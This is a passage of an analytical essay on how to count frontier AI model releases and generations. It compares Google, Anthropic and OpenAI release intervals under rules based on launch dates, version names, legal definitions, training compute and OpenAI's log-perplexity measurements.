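Dating by stable versions would change the series even more, because Google's top tier would have no third generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro became stable on 17 June 2025, after 84 days and several revisions under the same name. The changelog lists no stable version of 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro. Google shut down the preview of 3 Pro on 9 March 2026, 111 days after its launch, and pointed the old name to 3.1 Pro. The next top-tier model to become generally available was Argon, on 13 October 2026, 483 days after 2.5 Pro.

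Like Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google has upgraded models without changing their version numbers. It released a second stable version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 September 2024. Counting that version as a separate release would split the 300-day interval between Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0 into intervals of 222 and 78 days.

### Flash models without a Pro

After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, the next four releases in the table are all Flash models. Google planned a 3.5 Pro, but 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that it missed a June launch and that Google was still testing it with partners in July. Google later shelved it. The Flash tier went from 3.5 to 3.8 without a matching Pro model, and its last two releases came after intervals of only 23 and 20 days.

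Whether these Flash models count as frontier releases depends on how close they had come to Pro. Google called 3.5 Flash its most intelligent model "for sustained frontier performance on agentic and coding tasks", which suggests that it had overtaken 3.1 Pro for some uses. But Google mainly emphasized efficiency, planning and a lower price when describing 3.6 Flash, and it called 3.7 Flash a "workhorse". If only the Pro tier and its Gemini 4 successors count, there were no frontier releases in the 223 days between 3.1 Pro and Argon.

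Some of these models were also available only very briefly. Google withdrew 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, 56 days after its launch, and began automatically redirecting requests for it to 3.8 Flash. By comparison, Anthropic had kept Opus 4.1 in the Claude apps for 164 days.

### Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

With Gemini 4, Google replaced the Pro and Flash names with those of chemical elements. TecAdmin describes Carbon as the most capable reasoning model and Neon as nearly as good but faster. Argon uses fewer tokens than Carbon, and Hydrogen replaces Flash for everyday use. The models' ranking does not follow the elements' atomic weights.

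Reports give different release dates for Carbon because Google released it in two steps. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* dates the announcement to 28 October, with access for selected security specialists. TecAdmin lists Carbon under 10 November, the date of general availability, as does Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's changelog. NewsBricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) gives both dates and reports that Google limited early access so it could gather feedback and strengthen its safety measures.

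Under the launch-date rule, 28 October is the better choice, because the first group were users of Carbon and not only evaluators. Google wanted their feedback, but Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports that they had also used Carbon to find previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which is normal work for a security company.

Argon had a similar two-step release. Google announced it with restricted access on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026), and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) confirm general availability on 13 October. The restricted phase lasted 13 days for both Argon and Carbon, so their restricted releases were 28 days apart, as were their general releases. Mediafax reported that Argon came out two weeks before Carbon, which is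 right only if Argon's general release is compared with Carbon's restricted one.

The choice matters less for the gap between whole-number versions, which is 316 days to Argon's restricted launch and 329 to its general release. If Gemini 4 is dated from Carbon instead, because it is the stronger model, the gap is 344 days.

Google launched all four models within 49 days, an average of 16 days apart, but they are different sizes of one generation rather than successive improvements. Their uses still overlapped. On 10 November, Google was recommending Argon over Carbon for most ordinary tasks, and eight days later Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app for paying subscribers.

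### Months between whole numbers, weeks between releases

| | Claude 4 to Fable 5 | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number gap | 383 days | 316 days |
| Intervals between releases in the main tables | 7 | 6 |
| Average interval | 55 days | 53 days |
| Shortest and longest interval | about 10 and 111 days | 20 and 93 days |

The two averages are almost the same, and both are close to OpenAI's 56 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. At either company, counting every release in the main tables gives an interval six or seven times shorter than counting only whole-number versions. Adding the smaller text models released on other days, such as Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, brings both averages to just under 40 days.

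The two companies' average intervals are similar, but their customers received very different tiers of model. All seven of Anthropic's intervals end with a model from the Opus tier or above, while four of Google's six end with a Flash model. Excluding Mythos Preview, which most customers could not use, lengthens Anthropic's average only to 64 days. Excluding the four Flash models raises Google's average to 158 days, based on 93 days from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro and 223 from 3.1 Pro to Argon.

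## Counting by name, product tier and legal definition

Anyone with a list of launches can count every named model, only flagships, or only whole-number releases. They can also borrow the definition of a new model from a law or a company's safety policy. These rules are easy to apply because nobody has to test a model or estimate how a developer trained it. But each depends on a judgment somebody made for another purpose, such as selling a product or assigning legal duties.

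### OpenAI's 2026 under three rules

*एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 14 OpenAI models launched in 2026 up to 18 November. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counts six OpenAI flagships up to 22 September. Only one launch that year, GPT-6 Astra, introduced a new whole version number.

The two press counts end 57 days apart. In that time OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so Amar Ujala's list would have had 10 entries on 22 September, when the other count was six. Comparing its full count of 14 with six therefore exaggerates the difference between the two counting rules.

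*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on AI-written code, has a longer list in its supplement. It includes 16 OpenAI models from 2026, 15 of them released by 22 September. The table below gives all the counts as of both dates.

| Rule and list | By 22 September | By 18 November | Days per model, to 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every named model, Kadam | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| Every named model, Amar Ujala | 10 | 14 | 23 |
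| Flagships, 新智元 | 6 | 7 | 46 |
| Flagships, from OpenAI's launch dates | 5 | 6 | 54 |
| Whole numbers | 1 | 1 | 322 |

Kadam's list stops in October, so its November figure adds GPT-6.1 Terra and the two GPT-6.2 models. The November figure for 新智元 adds GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column is the 322 days from 1 January to 18 November divided by the number of models.

The 322 days for whole-number versions is the length of the whole period, because only one such launch fell inside it. The interval between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra was 392 days. Dividing a period by a count works reasonably well for frequent events, but with only one or two events, the result depends mostly on where the period starts and ends.

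### Every named model

Counting every named model roughly measures the work of testing everything a developer sells. It measures progress poorly, because a cheap model and a flagship each add one to the total.

The count also depends on who compiles the list. Amar Ujala includes GPT-5.4 mini but leaves out GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.5 Pro, which is why its total is 14 rather than 19. There are good reasons to exclude some of these models, since a "Pro" version may only use more computation per answer, as o3-pro did. But Amar Ujala doesn't state its criterion, so a reader can't tell whether a rising total would mean more launches or a looser definition.

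Kadam's full table, which covers many more developers, has 338 rows for January 2025 to October 2026, or about one every two days. That rate is a poor guide to how quickly any one company releases models. The groups for Claude, OpenAI and Gemini together contain 70 rows, about a fifth of the total. The rest come from dozens of other developers, and some describe very small models, such as Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters.

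Some rows in Kadam's table cover several models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna share a row, and so do ten versions of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. Kadam leaves out image, video and speech models, and those built for a single field such as medicine. The table dates releases only by month, so it can show how many models came out but not the length of a 20-day gap. It also dates restricted launches in different ways. Claude Mythos Preview appears under April 2026, when only selected partners had it, but GPT-5.6 appears under July, after a partner preview in June.

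*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) counts OpenAI's models by API identifier, the exact name a developer's software uses to request a fixed version. This separates versions that share a product name. The study covers 23 versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, including every version-specific identifier in OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5 line that still worked on 13 September 2026. Models that OpenAI had already shut down are therefore missing, which makes the method unsuitable for reconstructing a long series of releases.

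Most of OpenAI's model identifiers contain a date, but those for GPT-5.6 contain a code name instead, so the study used the creation time in OpenAI's records. All three GPT-5.6 models had the same creation date, so the study ordered them alphabetically. According to the study, such dates may not match those of public announcements.

### Flagships only

Counting only flagships excludes most of the cheaper variants. Of the 14 models Amar Ujala lists, eight were below the top of OpenAI's range when they launched. The other six are GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which match the six flagships found from OpenAI's launch dates. This rule comes closest to showing how often a developer's best available model changed.

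新智元 does not list the six flagships it counted by 22 September, and only five of the models above were out by then. The sixth could be GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-6 Sol, depending on whether a flagship must be the most capable model or only a prominent one. GPT-5.3-Codex is a doubtful entry because OpenAI built it for writing software. Without it, OpenAI would have had four flagships by that date.

The article dates the release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April 2026, and Kadam and Amar Ujala both put it in April. The 113 days between GPT-5.4 and the GPT-5.6 preview therefore split into intervals of 49 and 64 days.

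Pooling companies makes the flagship rule much less informative. 新智元 also counts eight Anthropic flagships by 22 September, which matches the number of 2026 launches at the top of Anthropic's range. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic released 14 flagships in 265 days, or one every 19 days. Adding at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers gives the headline figure of about one every six days. On the same count, OpenAI averaged 44 days per flagship and Anthropic averaged 33. The pooled figure reflects how often someone following the whole industry has a new model to look at. It also treats each company's best model as equally advanced, though a smaller developer's flagship may be less advanced.

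A flagship count also stays the same when a developer gives a cheap model abilities that only its flagship had before, even though many more users may gain those abilities.

### Whole numbers only

Counting only new whole-number versions requires the fewest decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each started one new whole-number series in 2026, with GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4. Amar Ujala credits the same companies with 37 models that year, so this method leaves out more than nine-tenths of its list.

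Counting by name leaves only the launches that developers chose to present as major steps. These launches are useful evidence about product strategy, and their dates are easy to check. But the choice of version number can reflect marketing or product design, as with GPT-4.5. One launch per company per year is also too few to distinguish a change of pace from an ordinary delay.

For families released in stages, the rule should count only the first model with each new number. GPT-6 Astra launched 19 days before GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and counting all three as whole-number releases would give OpenAI three generations in a month.

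### European law: one pretraining run, one model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, so regulators need to know when a provider has made a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pretraining run. Under the guidelines, anything the same provider later builds from that run is part of the same model, whether it is built before or after the model goes on the market.

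The Commission would treat several point releases from one pretraining run as one model, whatever their names. It chose this broad reading because developers revise models repeatedly, and techniques such as merging the weights of several models make it hard to distinguish one model from another.

Under this reading, a point release is still subject to scrutiny. Providers must keep a model's documentation up to date throughout its lifecycle. If the model presents systemic risk as defined in the Act, they must also keep assessing and reducing that risk. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have capabilities advanced enough to put it in the systemic-risk class.

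The legal timetable also differs from the launch timetable. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed or will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts, so the notice can come long before the public hears of the model. Under the guidelines, a provider can also place a model on the market without launching it, for example by using it internally for work essential to a service it sells.

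A different test applies when another company modifies the model. That company normally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

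The Commission made the test proportional because larger models need more computation to train on the same amount of new data. A fixed limit would catch small changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones.

The two tests can classify identical work differently. Reinforcement learning that uses half as much computation as the original training normally produces a new model with a new provider if a customer does it, but legally the model stays the same if the original developer does it. This difference makes sense for assigning responsibility, since the original developer is already answerable for the model and the customer is not, but it makes much less sense as a measure of technical progress.

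Compute is also an imperfect guide to how much a modification matters. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that some institutions have materially changed a model's capabilities with modest data and far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first and described the test as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

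The Commission's definition counts models by pretraining run, the most expensive step in making a model. Outsiders can seldom apply this rule because developers rarely disclose which releases share a run.

### California's SB 53 and Anthropic's safety policy

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report must include the model's release date.

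SB 53 does not specify how large a modification must be to count as substantial. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in a published safety framework how they decide what counts. Two companies could therefore make similar changes and reach different conclusions about whether they had a new model to report. The law is still useful for counting releases because it creates a public, dated record. It also excludes access given mainly for evaluation, much as the launch-date rule does.

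Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, used to set numerical rules for when to repeat those tests. The first version, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new technique produces a model as good as one that would previously have needed four times the computation, effective compute has risen fourfold even though the amount of computation used is the same.

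Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger and measured it from the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so small increases counted cumulatively. Three successive releases that each multiplied effective compute by 1.6 would together multiply it by about 4.1, enough to trigger a new assessment even though no single release would.

The same version extended the time limit from three months to six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no precise way to measure what those improvements added. A time limit is useful because it still applies when a developer launches nothing, and a model can become more capable through better tools or training before it gets a new name.

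Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and reorganised the policy around Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months. The reports assess the risks from the company's models as a group, so the number of reports does not show the number of releases. Anthropic launched six models at the top of its range in the 165 days from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2, and a single report could cover several of them.

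### Whether point releases should count

Point releases are arguably worth counting because each one is a new system to which earlier test results may not apply. In OpenAI's own comparisons, collected by Iacono, GPT-5.6 scored 15.1 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 11 points higher on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. He warns that such comparisons also reflect changes in prompts, tools and test software. Even so, gains of that size could make it practical to use the new version for a task that the previous one usually failed.

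Point releases can also change how a model behaves under its default settings. According to 新智元, Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium in Opus 5.5, and software that turned off the model's thinking mode in the old way received an error. Anthropic advised developers to repeat their effort tests rather than carry over settings from Opus 5.

Iacono calls this kind of change system distance. It covers everything around the model that can affect a result, including reasoning effort, search, memory and request routing. He treats it as separate from calendar and generational distance, and he measured only calendar distance in his audit. A count of releases measures part of generational distance. A researcher who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 with default settings changes both the model and the system.

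One argument against counting releases by name is that many point releases are retrained, specialised or cheaper versions of one model, so testing all of them adds less information than testing the same number of distinct models. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day. A safety method that works on all three would be counted as passing three tests, but the models probably share much of their data and training. Testing all three may also miss a failure that occurs only in more capable systems.

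Researchers also need time to learn from each release. The typical study in Iacono's audit appeared 281 days after the newest model it covered. At its 2026 pace of one flagship every 54 days, OpenAI would launch about five more in that time. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and its Codex coding tool on 14 October, only 174 days after launch. Counting each of these flagships as a separate chance to find and fix a problem would greatly overstate how many chances researchers can use.

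The best way to count releases depends on the purpose. Someone responsible for a deployed product should treat every point release as new, because even a small change can break a safeguard. Someone estimating how many generations remain before a dangerous capability should count far fewer releases, and needs evidence that a release differs enough from its predecessor to expose new failures. Version numbers do not provide that evidence. OpenAI raised the version number by 0.1 for both GPT-5.6, released 64 days after GPT-5.5, and GPT-6.1 Sol, released seven days after GPT-6 Sol.

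## Counting by new base models and training compute

Technical counting rules define a generation by how a model was built rather than by its name. Under the base-model rule, each new pretraining run begins a generation, much as in the European Commission's guidelines. Under the compute rule, a generation begins when training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown by a fixed multiple. Both rules reflect the technology more closely than version numbers do, but developers disclose so little that outsiders have to estimate most of the inputs.

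### A hundredfold for each whole number

OpenAI's early version numbers roughly tracked training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025) describes each whole-number GPT before GPT-5 as about 100 times larger than the previous one. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, a million times as much as GPT-2. Dividing by 100 for each earlier generation gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²¹ for GPT-2. These are round numbers, and OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute.

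The interval under this rule depends on how fast compute grows. If compute multiplies by g each year, a k-fold increase takes ln k / ln g years. At fivefold annual growth, a hundredfold increase takes ln 100 / ln 5, or about 2.9 years. A tenfold increase takes half as long, about 1.4 years.

| Growth in training compute per year | Tenfold step | Hundredfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
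| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |

Josh You, an analyst at the research institute Epoch AI, told *Transformer* that tenfold growth every year was unrealistic. He thought a hundredfold larger model every three years might be feasible, though that would take roughly fivefold growth a year.

The 1,020 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4 fit the fivefold row almost exactly, since a hundredfold increase over that period is growth of 5.2 times a year. A hundredfold increase over the 469 days between GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have required growth of about 36 times a year, which was probably possible only because GPT-2 had been so cheap to train. If OpenAI had kept to fivefold annual growth after GPT-4, a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have been due in January 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5 more than five months before that, with less than 100 times GPT-4's compute.

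Raw compute also leaves out improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. With raw compute growing fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would then take about 2.1 years instead of 2.9.

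That estimate is rough, because the largest training runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of the round figure for GPT-4. Efficiency gains at the frontier could be quite different, but a compute rule that ignores them almost certainly makes generations look too long.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 break the pattern

If a full version number marks a hundredfold increase in training compute, GPT-4.5 should have used about ten times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was its largest model but did not say by how much. If compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased 23-fold in the 716 days between the two models, so a tenfold increase would have been somewhat below that trend.

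GPT-4.5 also disappointed many people. You believed that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called "Claude 3.6 Sonnet"), a smaller model. A new generation defined by compute can therefore not be clearly better than existing products.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, reversing the trend. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024. With these methods, tripling post-training compute could improve a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance.

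A shortage of chips made the cheaper route more attractive. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You estimates that the newer H100 has about three times the A100's performance, so a run 100 times larger would occupy some 800,000 H100s for months. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, some of which it needed for serving ChatGPT and running experiments.

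Under a strict compute rule, GPT-5 did not begin a new generation. It belongs to the generation that GPT-4.5 began, or arguably to GPT-4's if a new generation requires a hundredfold increase in training compute. This conflicts with almost any other view of GPT-5, which replaced both GPT-4o and o3 as OpenAI's main model.

xAI's Grok 4 poses a similar problem for the rule. Some observers suggested that xAI had completed a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but the publication Transformer considered the claim dubious and reported other estimates closer to 10²⁶. Despite its scale, Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

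Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to resume the old trend and use more compute than GPT-4.5. The quality of GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether it did, because better data or more post-training could also explain the improvement. You's October 2025 forecast was that no training run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. If he was right, the hundredfold step from GPT-4 will have taken at least 3.8 years, and none of the 2026 flagships completed it. Testing the forecast would require compute figures for those models.

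The evidence on GPT-5.5 is also indirect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* says that larger models are often slower to run but that GPT-5.5 matches the speed of GPT-5.4. This hints that GPT-5.5 is larger but doesn't indicate its size. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* notes that OpenAI disclosed few details about how it built the model.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

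OpenAI released much better evidence about its base models on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charts how well its base models since GPT-3.5 predict the same text, measured by log-perplexity (also called cross-entropy loss).

To calculate log-perplexity, OpenAI gives a model some text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the actual next token, its error at that point is −ln p. Log-perplexity is the average of these errors, so lower is better, and a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would score 0.

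The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their ability to predict code a poor measure of their general ability. The series therefore cannot measure the first two whole-number gaps.

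Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and says OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 produced what he calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects new capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset, with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that it scored 0.819, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted by AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

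| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by comparison with MAI-2 Base | roughly 0.82 | 44% |
| Model behind the mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The last column converts each score into a geometric mean, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Small differences compound because a model makes a prediction at every token, and a long piece of code has thousands of tokens.

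Pachocki associates GPT-3.5's score with fluent conversation, GPT-4's with useful step-by-step reasoning, and scores below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz questions how much of the mathematical improvement came from the lower score, since many other things about the models were improving at the same time.

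### Whether pretraining stood still until 2026

Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

A statistical fit to the same data supports him. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's 13 models by release date for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year on the earlier line and about 0.156 a year on the later one, 7.1 times as fast.

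The slow line falls by only about 0.07 between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the bend in February 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, so the models between GPT-4 and the bend show almost no net improvement. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched only 197 days after GPT-5.2, scored roughly 0.09 below GPT-4.

If a generation is a fall of 0.08, the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, it takes 3.6 years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one. The later rate is much less certain because it is based on only about nine months of releases. Plotting models by release date can also exaggerate a change of pace. A developer that holds back one model and then releases several together will appear to improve suddenly, even if it trained them at regular intervals.

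GPT-4.5 makes the flat period harder to interpret because OpenAI's best base model improved during it, even though its most widely used models did not improve. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 scored similarly, although GPT-5.5 launched 420 days later. OpenAI apparently had a base model in February 2025 that was well ahead of the ones behind its later GPT-5 releases.

The published figures suggest four levels, at about 0.99, 0.91, 0.82 and 0.76. Most people first encountered the first level through ChatGPT, and GPT-4 reached the second 104 days after ChatGPT's release. The later gaps depend on which models first reached 0.82 and 0.76.

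OpenAI did not name the model at 0.76. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the LessWrong forum guesses from the chart's labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model from the same pretraining run, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. If Pachocki meant the same model, GPT-6.2's launch can serve as the date for 0.76.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the obvious candidate for the 0.82 level, but some outside analysts expected GPT-5.6 to share its base model with GPT-5.5. If it does, and if GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, GPT-4.5 had already reached this level in February 2025.

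| First model at about 0.82 | Days from GPT-4 to that model | Days from that model to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,200 | 144 |
| GPT-4.5 | 716 | 628 |

The first row suggests that the time per level fell by almost 90%, but in the second row it fell by only 12%. OpenAI's main product line accelerated by either count, but much of that acceleration could be the company catching up with a base model it already had.

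gw offers a separate estimate of the latest interval. "Spud", OpenAI's code name for a new base model, appeared around March 2026, and gw allows five to six months from Spud to the base of GPT-6.2. That is close to the six months per step implied by the later line that Cotra and colleagues fitted. The two figures aren't independent, because gw was trying to explain that line.

### Objections to the measure

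A change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, might have created part of the flat period. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, while GPT-4o uses o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change.

The concern matters because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose a file has 250 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model scores 0.91, for a total error of 227.5. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 230 tokens, a model with the same total error scores 0.99. It would appear to have dropped to GPT-3.5's level, even though it predicts the file just as well.

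These token counts are invented, but they show that an uncorrected change of 8% could hide a step as large as GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The tokenizer changed with GPT-4o in 2024, so the change could hide progress after GPT-4 but could not alone cause the fall in 2026. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total error by the length of the original file, so it doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

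The held-out dataset is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Since every model is tested on the same code, a few unusually difficult files would raise all the scores together and affect comparisons between models less than the scores themselves. A bigger problem is that one company's code may not represent the range of text a general model needs to predict.

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. One possible cause is that OpenAI's 2026 models trained on more text resembling its internal code, which could make their scores fall sharply without an equal improvement elsewhere.

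In their own experiment, Patel and Han varied the training data, so they judged that loss on a fixed dataset could not fairly compare their models and used ten benchmarks instead. The training data for OpenAI's base models surely also changed over four years. A second series on ordinary prose or scientific papers would help show whether the 2026 improvement was general.

The measure's largest omission is chain-of-thought reasoning, the kind that o1 and o3 do, which OpenAI concedes greatly increases capability without lowering log-perplexity. A count based on this measure would therefore miss both models if they used an existing base model. Mowshowitz thinks a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture.

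Pachocki also warns that the lowest possible score is unknown. Some details of code, such as a programmer's choice of variable name, are unpredictable even in principle, so no model can reach 0. If the floor were 0.6, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 21% of the avoidable error, and the smaller step from 0.82 to 0.76 would remove 27%. The same fall in score is therefore a larger improvement at lower scores, so counting one generation for every fall of 0.08 would undercount later generations.

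His other two caveats are that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about and that companies' scores are hard to compare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers made the related point that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Microsoft could make its comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol only because it had both OpenAI's dataset and the same tokenizer. On 30 November, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, so Claude and Gemini generations could not be counted this way.

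Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. Such a limit would make a score an official boundary between generations. He did not propose a first limit or a date for one.

### How outsiders infer a shared base model

Without such disclosures, analysts look for traces of pretraining in the released model. The easiest to check is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has little or no training data. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.2* lists a cutoff of 31 August 2025 for that model, 11 months after GPT-5.1's cutoff of 30 September 2024. This gap suggests that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.2 from scratch. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 have the same cutoff as GPT-5.2, which suggests that they share its base model. GPT-5.5's cutoff is 1 December 2025.

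A later cutoff does not always mean a new pretraining run, because developers often train an existing base model further on newer or better text, a stage called mid-training. OpenAI says that algorithmic progress can blur the distinction between training phases, so even an insider might find it hard to say where one base model ends and the next begins.

Price and speed provide clues to a model's size. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) compared OpenAI's models at the end of 2024. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens, GPT-4 Turbo cost $30, and GPT-4o cost $10. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Using a model of what Nvidia's chips cost to run, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned that he could easily be wrong by a factor of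 two.

A gap that large is good evidence that GPT-4o had a different base model from GPT-4, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o used less training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer can train a smaller model on much more text and use as much compute as before.

Small price changes are weaker evidence of a new base model. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens, GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and GPT-5.5 cost $5. The doubling at GPT-5.5 fits OpenAI's hint that the model was larger. But GPT-5.4 could handle more than twice as much text at once as GPT-5.2, which might explain its higher price even if the base model was the same. Newer servers and changes in profit margin also affect prices.

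Analysts can look for a shared base by testing models' recall of obscure facts. They ask several models about the deaths of little-known people and plot each model's accuracy by month of death. Accuracy should rise and fall in roughly the same months for models with the same base, even if post-training has changed how they answer. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 appear to share a dip for deaths in late 2023 that GPT-5.2 lacks, which supports the conclusion from the cutoffs. Analysts have also placed GPT-4o and, with less evidence, o3 in the same family as the first three models.

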